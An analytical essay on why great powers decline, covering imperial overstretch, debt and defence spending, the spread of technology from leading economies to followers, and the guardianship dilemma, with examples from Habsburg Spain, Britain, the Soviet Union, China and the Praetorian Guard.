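Expansion can leave an empire with less frontier to guard relative to its territory. When a roughly circular empire doubles its radius, its frontier doubles while its area quadruples. But messages to the edge take twice as long, and the new neighbours may be harder to fight than the old ones.

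### The marginal province

Suppose that five provinces lie at increasing distances from a capital, and that its ruler conquers them in order.

| Province | Tribute a year | Garrison cost a year | Gain from adding it | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 28 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | −8 | 20 |

Profit peaks at 30 with three provinces, so the ruler should stop there. With all five, the empire still makes 20 a year, so its finances look sound even though the last two provinces lose money. If garrison costs rose by half, perhaps because the neighbours had acquired better weapons, the five garrisons would cost 60, which is all the tribute the provinces pay. Giving up the two outermost provinces would then restore a profit of 21.

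Some rulers have retreated in this way. In 117 CE the Roman emperor Hadrian gave up the Mesopotamian lands that his predecessor Trajan had just conquered, though he kept Dacia, which had gold mines. A ruler can also make a province cheaper to hold by governing it through its existing elite.

It is harder to know where to stop expanding when one province protects another. If giving up the fourth province would add 3 to the cost of guarding the third, it makes sense to keep the fourth at a loss of 2. But the same argument can justify taking a fifth province to protect the fourth. The British invaded Afghanistan in 1839 to keep Russian influence away from India, and lost almost the whole Kabul garrison when it retreated in 1842.

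Rulers may also expand too far because the people who gain from expansion bear little of the burden. The political scientist Snyder studied this in *Myths of Empire* (1991), comparing Germany before the First World War, Japan between the wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after 1945 and the United States in the Cold War. He blames overexpansion most directly on the belief that only expansion could keep the state safe. Groups with a narrow interest in conquest, armaments or economic self-sufficiency promoted this belief to justify policies they benefited from, and in the worst cases it persisted long after those policies had made the state less secure.

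Such groups can get their way by trading support, which political scientists call logrolling. Suppose each of three groups wants an expedition that would bring it 4 and cost taxpayers 6, and each group pays a tenth of the country's taxes. If they back one another, all three expeditions go ahead and each group gains 2.2 after tax, but the country as a whole loses 6. In Germany before 1914, industrialists got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners got tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. Snyder expected the worst overexpansion where a few such groups shared power, as in Germany and Japan, and thought democracies and countries with a single ruling body found it easier to pull back.

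### Kennedy's thesis

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that a state usually needs wealth to support its military power, and military power to acquire and protect its wealth. If it diverts too many of its resources from creating wealth to military purposes, its power is likely to weaken in the long run. A state that overextends itself, by conquering too much territory or fighting costly wars, risks spending more on expansion than it gains from it. The risk is greater if its economy is already in relative decline.

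Kennedy used the term "imperial overstretch" for a lasting gap between a power's commitments and the resources it has to meet them. He thought the United States was overstretched in 1987 because it could not defend all its interests and allies at once. He also suggested, as a rough threshold, that a country spending more than 10 per cent of its output on arms over the long term is likely to grow more slowly, and that the figure might be 5 per cent for a structurally weak economy.

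The table compares some powers with this threshold. The range for Castile, the dominant kingdom of Habsburg Spain, is based on military spending of about 61 per cent of crown revenue and estimates that this revenue was 2.7 to 9.5 per cent of output.

| Power | Period | Military spending as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Castile | 1566–96 | Between about 1.6 and 5.8% |
| Britain | 1913 | 3.2% |
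| Britain | 1933 | 2.4% |
| Soviet Union | Mid-1980s | 15 to 17% (CIA estimate) |
| United States | Mid-1980s | About 6% |
| United States | 2024 | About 3% |

Only the Soviet Union was clearly above 10 per cent. The figure for Castile is too uncertain to show whether it exceeded even the lower threshold.

### The debts of Philip II

Spain is the standard example of overstretch because Philip II, who was at war for nearly all of his reign (1556–1598), failed to pay his debts on time in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. But Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, reconstructed Castile's yearly accounts from 1566 to 1596, partly from 416 loan contracts in the royal archive, and concluded that he could afford his debts.

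Philip never defaulted on his long-term bonds, which were secured on particular taxes. He defaulted only on expensive short-term loans from bankers. The bankers recovered 62 per cent of what he owed them after the default of 1575, mostly in new long-term bonds, and 80 per cent after the default of 1596. Drelichman and Voth attribute the defaults to temporary shortages of cash, which often followed a drop in silver shipments from America.

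The ratio of debt to revenue stays steady if the surplus before interest offsets the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate of revenue. Philip paid 9.4 per cent interest on average while his revenue grew by 3.4 per cent a year. With a gap of 6 percentage points and a debt of nearly six years' revenue, he needed a surplus of about 35 per cent of revenue to keep that ratio steady. His surplus averaged 31.5 per cent, and his debt was 5.7 times revenue in his last decade or so, slightly less than in the years before 1575.

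Philip had inherited the Low Countries, which were among the richest provinces in Europe, but they became unprofitable because their people rebelled. Between 1566 and 1596 Castile spent 77 million ducats on the army there, more than half its military budget, and local taxes covered far too little of the cost. A rebellion could happen as easily in the first province in the table as in the fifth.

Drelichman and Voth argue that continuing the war was still a reasonable gamble. If the Armada, the fleet that Philip sent against England in 1588, had succeeded and the Dutch revolt had then collapsed, they calculate that he could have ended his reign with debts of 39 million ducats instead of 66 million. Their calculation assumes that victory would have brought peace, but Philip might have started another war. Even so, their accounts make it hard to argue that debt had already ruined Spain by 1598.

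### Britain and the Soviet Union

Ferguson (2025) reports in *Ferguson's Law* that British military spending settled at around 3 per cent of output between the Boer War and 1914. Britain lost its economic lead in the decades around 1900 without an unusual military burden, so heavy military spending can't be the main reason for that loss.

Britain may still have been overstretched, because a state can have too many commitments even with a small military budget. Its empire reached its greatest extent in 1923, while the government was cutting the armed forces. When Britain later had to fight Germany, Italy and Japan together, it clearly had too few forces to meet its commitments. It had planned to send a fleet to defend Singapore, but it needed most of its ships elsewhere, and Japan captured the base in February 1942. Low military spending is therefore weak evidence that a state isn't overstretched,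 though it does suggest that military spending isn't draining the economy.

The Soviet Union fits Kennedy's argument better. The CIA estimated that it spent 15 to 17 per cent of its output on arms, which would be well over twice the American share. It also supplied Eastern Europe with oil and gas at low prices for much of the Cold War. Its economic growth fell from more than 5 per cent a year in the 1950s to about 2 per cent by the early 1980s.

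These estimates are uncertain because Soviet prices did not reflect real costs. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the military share, mainly because it concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought. It is also hard to separate the effects of military spending from those of central planning, whose failings would have slowed growth anyway.

### Objections and Kennedy's reply

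Military spending doesn't always slow economic growth. American military contracts supported early computers, microchips and the network that became the internet. The American economy grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s despite heavy defence spending, and Taiwan and South Korea grew very fast while maintaining large armies. The economist Emile Benoit found in 1973 that developing countries with larger military burdens tended to grow faster. Later studies conflict, partly because fast growth makes it easier to pay for an army. A fairer test would compare military spending with what the country would otherwise have done with the money.

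Kennedy's timing also damaged his reputation. Cox (2023), in *For over 30 years, Paul Kennedy's The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, recalls that the book appeared in 1987, when American debt was rising sharply under President Reagan and many analysts expected Japan to overtake the United States. Within five years the Japanese boom had ended and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Kennedy had described serious Soviet weaknesses but written that the country was not close to collapse.

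Kennedy's defenders replied that he had written about both superpowers, and that the Soviet Union had collapsed much as his theory would suggest. Cox quotes a Norwegian historian who thought that Soviet events fitted the theory "almost perfectly". The United States also reduced the burden that had worried Kennedy, as its military spending fell to about 3 per cent of GDP by 2000.

In 2002 Kennedy conceded in the *Financial Times* that no state had ever had a military lead as large as that of the United States, and that the country maintained it astonishingly cheaply. But he still held that differences in economic growth would shift power between states, as they always had. This part of his argument has held up better, since China's rise narrowed the American lead more than military spending did. It would also apply even to a leading state with no overseas commitments, because it concerns relative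 growth.

### Tainter and complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter made a broader argument, in which holding territory is only one of the demands on a society's resources. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and levels of administration that all need resources. Societies tend to start with the solutions that work best and need the fewest resources, so each further increase in complexity brings a smaller benefit.

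A kingdom with no tax records might double its revenue by hiring a hundred clerks to find out who owns what. The next hundred would mostly check the work of the first. Eventually the government needs more clerks just to keep revenue steady, and it has little to spare when there is an invasion or a bad harvest. Some subjects may then be better off without the government. Tainter defined collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of complexity, and thought it could be a sensible way for the people who lived through it to save resources.

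Researchers can count officials or levels of administration, and the Seshat project has scored hundreds of past societies in roughly this way. Measuring the benefit is much harder. A frontier force that never fights may have prevented an invasion or been useless, and the records look the same either way. Tainter and his colleagues have used modern substitutes, such as the falling number of patents per inventor, but patents vary widely in value. Tainter also accepts that new technology or a new source of energy can raise returns again. Unless researchers can estimate a society's returns in the period before it collapsed, they are likely to infer from the collapse that returns had fallen.

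### Debt service and defence

Ferguson's limit is much easier to measure. He argues that a great power risks losing its position when it spends more on debt service than on defence, an idea he credits to the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson. Governments are reluctant to miss payments to their lenders, and he thinks they usually find it easier to cut the armed forces than civilian programmes. The cuts weaken the state and show rivals that it is weaker. He defines debt service as interest plus repayments of principal in one place and as interest alone in another. The first definition gives a much higher figure for a government that borrows for short periods, because it is always repaying and replacing large debts.

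Counting only interest payments, the United States passed the limit in 2024, when it spent 3.1 per cent of GDP on net interest and about 3.0 per cent on defence. From the Cuban missile crisis to the fall of the Berlin Wall, net interest had averaged 1.8 per cent and defence 6.4 per cent. Ferguson projects that interest will be nearly double defence spending by 2049.

The gap has not closed since. The Fiscal Times (2025) reported that net interest on the public debt exceeded $1 trillion for the first time in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. CRFB's *CBO Estimates $2.0 Trillion Deficit for First 11 Months of FY 2026* (2026), from a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, put the gross national debt at $40 trillion and annual interest still above defence spending, even though military spending rose by 4 per cent in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional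 Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

The economist Baker, in *Elite Historian Niall Ferguson Wants to Bring Back Tax Farming*, points out that a country could satisfy the rule by wasting more money on weapons, or by counting roads and student loans as defence, as the United States did in the 1950s. Lower interest rates would also help a country meet the rule again without strengthening its army. He adds that investors were still lending to the American government for ten years at about 4.2 per cent, a lower rate than in the late 1990s, when its budget was in surplus.

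History also supports the rule less well than Ferguson suggests. Castile was over the limit from 1575 to 1583, but most of those years fall in the decade when, according to Drelichman and Voth, its finances were healthiest because a lull in the fighting had reduced military spending. Ferguson himself cites figures that put Britain over the limit for most of the eighteenth century, though other estimates disagree. In most years between 1818 and 1854, when Britain was approaching the height of its power, more than half of its government spending went on debt. Germany and Russia were within the limit in 1913, but both monarchies fell within five years.

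Britain's advantage over France in the eighteenth century was an interest rate about 2.4 percentage points lower. For the United States, too, the growth of debt relative to the economy is a more informative measure. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) puts the federal deficit at 5.9 per cent of GDP in fiscal 2025, of which a little over half was interest. If the interest rate roughly equals the growth rate, as Ferguson reports that CBO expects, the rest of the deficit adds nearly 3 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP every year. Congress could stop this by raising taxes or cutting spending. Baker blames low taxes, because federal spending is close to what CBO projected in 2009 but revenue is lower than projected by 3.7 per cent of GDP.

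### Cause or symptom

If overstretch causes a power's decline, the burden should grow before the power weakens, and it should be possible to trace how one led to the other. Seventeenth-century Spain meets both conditions. Its war with the Dutch resumed in 1621, and the chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, pressed the kingdoms outside Castile to supply men and money. Catalonia rebelled in 1640 after the crown quartered troops there. The Portuguese rebelled the same year, when the crown ordered their nobles to help put down the Catalans, and Portugal won its independence. Spain's worst debt figures come from later in the century. Payments on long-term bonds rose from 52 per cent of Castilian revenue in 1667 to 87 per cent twenty years later, while revenue was falling, so these figures are better evidence of decline than of its cause.

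France's borrowing to help the American colonists contributed to a financial crisis that forced Louis XVI to summon the Estates General, and the Revolution followed. The debt helped to destroy the monarchy, but it did not end French power, and within twenty years France dominated most of Europe.

The Ottoman Empire defaulted in 1875 after decades of struggling to tax its people effectively and losing territory to stronger neighbours. Its debts resulted largely from this weakness and then made it worse. European creditors took control of customs duties and tobacco taxes, and Ferguson reports some 17 army mutinies over unpaid wages between 1906 and 1908.

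Britain's empire became unaffordable mainly because of the two world wars. Before 1939 Indian taxpayers had paid for most of the Indian Army. Britain then agreed to cover much of the cost of using it abroad, and by the end of the Second World War Britain owed India more than £1 billion. Britain left India in 1947 and Palestine in 1948. Ferguson thinks Britain probably gained military strength as it gave up policing colonies, which is what one would expect if they had been costing more than they yielded.

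The Soviet Union gained no such relief. The military burden had helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev that the country needed reform. He withdrew the army from Afghanistan by February 1989, began to cut military spending and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall later that year. Reducing the burden did not save the union, which broke up in 1991. The peaceful loss of Eastern Europe had encouraged independence movements in the Soviet republics.

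## How leading powers lost their economic and technological lead

Britain's military burden was light, so the loss of its economic lead needs another explanation. One likely cause is that other countries can copy the new methods that the leading economy has to invent.

### Why followers can grow faster

A country that builds its first steelworks late can buy the best current design and hire engineers who have already run such a plant. It can often also borrow the money from the leader, because investors in a rich country look abroad for higher returns. British investors helped pay for American railways in the nineteenth century.

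Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that latecomers often industrialised in a different way, as well as at a different speed. Karl Marx had written that an advanced industrial country shows a less developed one its future, which Gerschenkron called a half-truth. British firms had started small and grown by reinvesting their profits. By the time Germany industrialised, a competitive plant was large and expensive, so big banks raised the capital and often supervised the firms they lent to. In Russia, which was even poorer, the state provided much of the funding through taxes and railway orders.

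Copying alone cannot take a follower past the leader in output per worker, because the closer the follower gets, the less there is left to copy. If its workers start out 40 per cent as productive as the leader's, and copying closes 3 per cent of the remaining gap each year, they are 87 per cent as productive after fifty years. When a follower does take the lead in output per worker, something else must explain it. But copying can be enough for a larger country to take the lead in total output. In this example, a follower with twice as many workers does so after only six years, when each of its workers is half as productive.

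In 1915 the American economist Thorstein Veblen described a penalty for taking the lead, in which older equipment holds the leader back. British railways, for example, used small coal wagons, and larger ones would have needed new sidings and loading gear at the mines and ports they served. But old equipment is less of a handicap than it seems. If an old loom costs 8 pence a yard to run, and a new one costs 9 pence a yard (5 to run and 4 in capital), the leader is right to keep the old loom, and the newcomer's cloth costs more. The wagons were a real problem because mine owners and merchants owned many of them while railway companies owned the track, so nobody could easily change both.

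### From the Dutch Republic to Britain

In the seventeenth century the Dutch had the highest income per person in Europe. They sawed timber with windmills and built the fluyt, a cargo ship that needed only a small crew, so they could carry other countries' goods more cheaply than those countries could. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Dutch output per person in 1700 at about $2,130, in 1990 dollars, against $1,250 in Britain. But the Dutch numbered only about two million, and Britain's economy was already more than twice the size of theirs.

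The English learned from the Dutch but restricted their trade. The Dutch engineer Cornelius Vermuyden drained English fenland, and the Navigation Act of 1651 barred Dutch ships from bringing most other countries' goods to England. In the eighteenth century, Dutch investors lent heavily to the British government, while their own government had large war debts. Delegates from the Dutch provinces met in 1716 to repair the public finances but could not agree on any serious reform.

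Britain also had far more coal mines than the Dutch, who could not easily copy this advantage. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned so much coal that it was profitable mainly at coal mines. British engineers improved steam engines over the following century until they were profitable in factories and on railways too. In Macmillan's table, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 19.9 per cent in 1860, while the combined share of China and South Asia fell from 57 to 28 per cent.

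The Dutch stopped being a great power long before they lost their lead in income. On Maddison's figures, their output per person was still slightly above Britain's in 1820.

### Britain's bans, and its successors

Parliament tried to stop British skills from leaving the country. In 1719 it outlawed recruiting artisans for work abroad, and an artisan who ignored an official order to come home could lose his property. Between 1750 and the 1780s it banned the export of many textile machines and then of some metalworking tools.

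In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States without drawings. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt the mill's spinning machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son later ran one of the largest engineering works in Europe. Customs officers could not stop mechanics from taking abroad what they remembered, and British machine makers wanted foreign customers. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

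The table gives industrial output per person as a percentage of Britain's in the same year. The percentages are based on the economic historian Paul Bairoch's index numbers, which Macmillan reprints, and are rough for the early years.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 90 | 63 | 56 | 44 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| United States | 40 | 56 | 56 | 33 | 44 | 69 | 110 |
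| Germany | 80 | 50 | 36 | 23 | 29 | 52 | 74 |
| Russia | 60 | 38 | 28 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| China | 80 | 38 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 70 | 38 | 24 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bans probably did little to preserve Britain's lead over the United States and Germany, which was wider in 1860 than in 1830, even though Parliament had repealed the last of the bans in between. British industry was adopting new British machinery faster than foreigners could copy it. The table also shows that being behind brings little automatic advantage. China and India had the most to copy, yet they fell further behind for most of the period. India was under British rule, and China's government did little to promote modern industry until the 1860s.

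By 1900 the United States had passed Britain in total manufacturing output, though its output per person was only 69 per cent of Britain's. By 1913 it led per person too. Germany did not pass Britain per person before the First World War, but its larger population, about 67 million to Britain's 46 million, put its total output slightly ahead. The Modern History Sourcebook shows a wider gap in 1913, with Germany producing 17.7 per cent of the world's industrial output and Britain 14.0 per cent.

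### New industries, old interests and the spread of technology

The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson attribute these successions to leading sectors, a few new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The country that pioneers them earns something close to monopoly profits until the industries mature and rivals copy them. The next new industries may then appear in another country. Britain led in cotton, iron and railways. An English chemist, William Perkin, also discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes.

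The German case is also the main difficulty for this theory. Germany dominated dyes and much of modern chemistry, but its workers did not become as productive as Britain's, and the United States overtook Britain without leading in chemicals. Broadberry's estimates for separate sectors are further evidence against the theory. American factory workers were already about twice as productive as British ones around 1870, and that ratio had changed little by the First World War. The United States pulled ahead overall mainly by moving workers out of farming and raising productivity in services. Modelski and Thompson could answer that new industries matter for profits and weapons even when they do little to raise the average worker's productivity.

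The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that long stability weakens an economy. In his account, trade associations, unions and professional bodies are difficult to organise but rarely disband, so they accumulate in any country that avoids invasion and revolution. Most represent a small part of the population and can gain from rules that make the country poorer. If the members of one association earn 1 per cent of national income, and a rule that protects them brings them $10 million but costs the country $100 million, they bear only $1 million of that cost and gain $9 million overall. An organisation that represented half the country would bear $50 million of the cost, so it would not seek the rule. Enough of these protective rules make it slow and expensive to adopt new methods.

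Olson's best evidence that interest groups build up in stable societies and slow their growth came from the period after 1945. Germany and Japan, where dictatorship, defeat and occupation had swept away many old organisations, grew much faster than Britain, where they had survived. He also found that American states that had been politically stable for longer grew more slowly in the 1960s and 1970s. The usual objection is that the fast growers also had the most catching up to do, as West Germany and Japan did after the war and the poor American South did. Britain is also a difficult case for the theory, because it became the first industrial country after a century without a revolution. Olson replied that Britain's new industries grew up largely in places where the old town guilds had little power, but this makes the theory harder to test, because stability then matters only where interest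 groups are strong.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country takes the economic lead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more valuable. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with America's rise. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which one industry after another adopted.

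On his account, the deciding factor is how many ordinary engineers a country trains to use the technology. Britain trained them through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and the United States later did so through computer science degrees. His most useful case is Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s and should have overtaken the United States if leading sectors were decisive. But computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. A statistical comparison of a larger group of countries supports the link between engineering skills and the spread of computers.

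In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accept this shift of attention from invention to use. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's argument works only in retrospect, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technology will prove general-purpose, and the gains can take decades to appear. He also finds no politics in the book. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly want a way to predict which training systems will work. They also ask whether technology spreads because a state already has geopolitical ambitions, in which case its spread would be partly a result of the country's rise.

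Ding replies that the form of training has changed with each technology but its purpose has stayed the same. He concedes that the politics needs more work, and suggests that policies to spread a technology are hard to pass because their benefits are thinly distributed, while support for a single industry benefits a smaller and more obvious group. This is close to Olson's argument, and the two can be combined. Interest groups could explain why some countries adopt a technology slowly, which could in turn explain why they fall behind. Ding's theory has the best evidence of the three on why the United States overtook Britain, but it is based on only three industrial revolutions and could be wrong about the next one.

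### The nuclear monopoly

Economic leads shrink slowly enough that governments may not notice in time. The American lead in nuclear weapons, by contrast, was obvious. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the monopoly might last as long as twenty years. He was trying to buy up the world's supply of uranium and believed that the Soviet Union had very little good ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientific advisers to the government, had correctly guessed in 1944 that it would last three or four years. Soviet physicists knew that a bomb would work, which had been the greatest uncertainty for the Americans. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied details of the design, and the first Soviet bomb closely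 copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The Soviets found uranium at home and in central Europe. Congress had meanwhile forbidden sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

In 1946 the American government proposed putting atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first, and the talks failed. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build its own bomb, but President Truman never tried this.

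He had practical reasons. The United States had about nine atomic bombs at the end of 1946 and about fifty at the end of 1948. The Harmon report, a military study of May 1949, concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army could have responded by occupying much of western Europe. American voters had also just fought a long war and wanted their soldiers home.

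The American nuclear monopoly was less decisive in practice than it sounds, especially in its first three years. But Truman also chose restraint. A more ruthless government could have built bombs faster and tried to destroy the Soviet programme, though this would have caused terrible loss of life and might have failed. The monopoly, the only lead of this kind in history, lasted four years because Truman would not take that course and lesser measures did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

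### The American lead and China

In the wider economy, the United States has kept its lead much longer. It has led the other great powers in output per person for most of the past century, through electrification, mass production and computing, and its share of world GDP at market exchange rates was about a quarter in both 1980 and 2025. This is evidence against the view that diffusion soon removes every lead. Part of the explanation is that its challengers each lacked either the population or the productivity to match it. The Soviet Union had slightly more people but much lower productivity, while Japan came fairly close to American income per person but had half the population.

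China is the first challenger with enough people to pass the United States easily in total output without matching its productivity. It has already passed the United States if GDP is adjusted for China's lower prices, but not at market exchange rates. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that American GDP that year was $30.6 trillion, while Chinese GDP was $19.4 trillion at market exchange rates and about $41 trillion after the adjustment.

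The table also includes Beckley's proxy for net resources. The research figures come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from the Nature Index, which counts contributions to papers in selected science journals.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | 63 |
| The same, 2026 forecast | 65 |
| GDP adjusted for prices, 2025 | 134 |
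| Net resources at market exchange rates, 2025 | 10 |
| Net resources adjusted for prices, 2025 | 44 |
| Research spending adjusted for prices, 2023 | 96 |
| Contribution to selected science papers, 2024 | 145 |

Beckley's measure makes such a difference because it multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which equals GDP squared divided by population. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, so it would need about twice the American GDP to match the American score. GDP per person is meant to represent a country's surplus, but a reviewer in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains that Beckley also uses it as a proxy for military efficiency, which is quite different from surplus.

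Beckley's discount for population is probably too steep. Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz use a more direct method, subtracting the cost of subsistence from GDP. At $3 a day for each person, subsistence would cost China about $1.5 trillion a year, leaving more than $39 trillion of its price-adjusted output, still well above the American total. Policing, pensions and inefficient state firms also absorb resources, but they probably could not account for the whole difference between this result and Beckley's 44 per cent. His measure remains useful for poor countries, where subsistence takes up much of what people produce.

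In Drezner and colleagues' discussion of Japan, David Kang argues that Japan never had enough people to catch the United States, whereas China needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the American total. Ding answers that the Japanese challenge was real, because in the early 1990s Japan reached 85 per cent of American GDP per person and 71 per cent of total GDP, while China's total is still only around 65 per cent. But Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 per cent of American GDP per person would give it only about 43 per cent of the total. The two Japanese figures must use different prices, and the 71 per cent owes a lot to a very strong yen. Kang is right that its smaller population made Japan a much weaker challenger than China.

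Ding has a better case than Kang on productivity. He says China is further behind than its GDP suggests, while Kang cites Ding's own figure, that efficiency gains produced 78 per cent of Chinese growth between 1978 and 2007, as a sign that China can continue to catch up. But some of those gains came from letting farmers sell their crops and move to factories, which a country can do only once.

The theories also lead to different conclusions about China. It makes most of the world's solar panels, batteries and electric cars, so on the leading-sector view it is well on the way to taking the lead. Ding gives more weight to software engineering and to how many ordinary firms use information technology, and he finds the United States still ahead in both. If Chinese productivity stalls well below the American level while China dominates these manufacturing industries, that will be good evidence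 for Ding's theory.

### How much policy could have changed

Better policy could not have kept Britain ahead of the United States in total output, because immigration and natural increase had given the United States more than twice as many people by 1913. In 1870 British output per person was about 30 per cent above the American level. If Britain had maintained that margin until 1913, its economy would have been about 61 per cent as large as the American one, rather than 43 per cent. A richer Britain could still have afforded more ships.

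Policy mattered much more to the lead in output per person, and to whether followers caught up. Japan's government sent students abroad and hired foreign engineers after 1868. China's growth took off only after 1978, when its leaders opened the country to foreign firms and trade, although most of the methods it then adopted had been available for decades. A leading country can also obstruct its own progress. Wei and Solingen, who think renewable energy could become a general-purpose technology, cite the Trump administration's and Congress's efforts to block it.

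Attempts to stop a follower from catching up have a poor record, but they may work better when the technology is very hard to copy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and contain about 100,000 parts, so nobody could carry the design in his head as Slater did. But ASML's engineers can still change employers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML staff had built a prototype, and that it produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip.

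## Governors, generals and guards who turned on their rulers

Rulers have also lost power to the people they employed to protect it, sometimes while their state was stronger than any of its neighbours. An empire is too large for one person to run, so its ruler must put others in charge of soldiers and taxes. This creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people to do what their employer wants when they have their own interests and better information.

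Suppose a province yields 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and the ruler can't see the harvest. The governor can report a bad year every time and keep 40 whenever the year was good. A ruler who takes 120 from any governor caught lying must catch at least one false report in three to make lying unprofitable. But a governor who commands the local garrison can refuse to hand over the 120, and then the ruler has to fight a war to punish him.

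Distance made this worse. A letter from Syria could take weeks to reach Rome, so the governor needed authority to act without orders. He could also use that authority to prepare a revolt for weeks before anyone could respond.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to replace him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Foreign threats are usually thought to make it worse because the ruler needs a bigger army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this view overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies.

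In their model, a general's strength S is his resources multiplied by his competence, and the ruler's own guard has a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1) and costs the general c. He then has to face an outside threat of strength T, which he beats with probability S/(S + T). If he wins he gets 1 as the new ruler, or a smaller benefit b if he stayed loyal, and if he loses he gets nothing. He therefore stays loyal when

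b × S/(S + T) ≥ S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c.

The table uses invented values, with S = 4, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2.

| Outside threat | Chance of beating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The general rebels only when the threat of invasion is small. When it is large, an invader will probably take the throne from him, so seizing it is worth little, and the coup is no easier to carry out.

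A ruler who knows that the threat is only 1 can keep the general loyal by cutting the army's strength to about 2.2. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups shouldn't happen when the ruler knows how large the threat is, but do happen when only the general knows. If the ruler expects a threat of 12 and provides a strength of 4, the general rebels if the threat turns out to be 1. If the ruler provides only 2.2 and the threat turns out to be 12, the army is loyal but its chance of winning falls from 25 to about 16 per cent.

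McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that fit this account. Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less likely during wars, and Arbatli and Arbatli found the same for international crises. But soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities to seize the capital, so these findings don't show that fear of the enemy keeps them loyal.

Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that an army can also betray a ruler by refusing to fight his enemies. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it may have little reason to save the old one. In Romania in December 1989, the army stopped using force against protesters, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest within days. McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general gets nothing if the enemy wins, which is reasonable for a foreign conquest but not for many revolutions.

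### The Praetorians and the army emperors

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperor and was normally the only large body of troops near the capital. On the last night of 192, conspirators including the guard's commander had the emperor Commodus strangled. His successor, Pertinax, was short of money and tried to restore discipline. On 28 March 193 a few hundred guardsmen marched into the palace and killed him.

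The historian Cassius Dio, who was a senator at the time, describes what followed as an auction. Two men bid for the throne at the guard's camp, and Didius Julianus won by offering each guardsman 25,000 sesterces, several years' pay. The emperor relied on the guard to enforce his orders in Rome, so no one there could have stopped it, and the officer who should have reported plots within the guard had just taken part in one.

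But the guard was no match for a frontier army. Septimius Severus, who governed a province on the Danube, marched on Rome, and Julianus died after 66 days in power. Severus ordered the guardsmen to parade without their weapons, surrounded them and dismissed them all. He replaced them with soldiers from his own legions.

This dealt with the guard but not with the legions, which had now seen one of their generals win the throne. In 235 soldiers on the Rhine killed the last emperor of Severus's dynasty. Over the next fifty years armies proclaimed more than twenty emperors, and soldiers killed most of them. An emperor could be on only one frontier at a time, and a general who defended another could win over its troops with victories and loot. Aemilian beat the Goths on the Danube in 253, and his men proclaimed him emperor. They killed him about three months later, when a stronger army approached.

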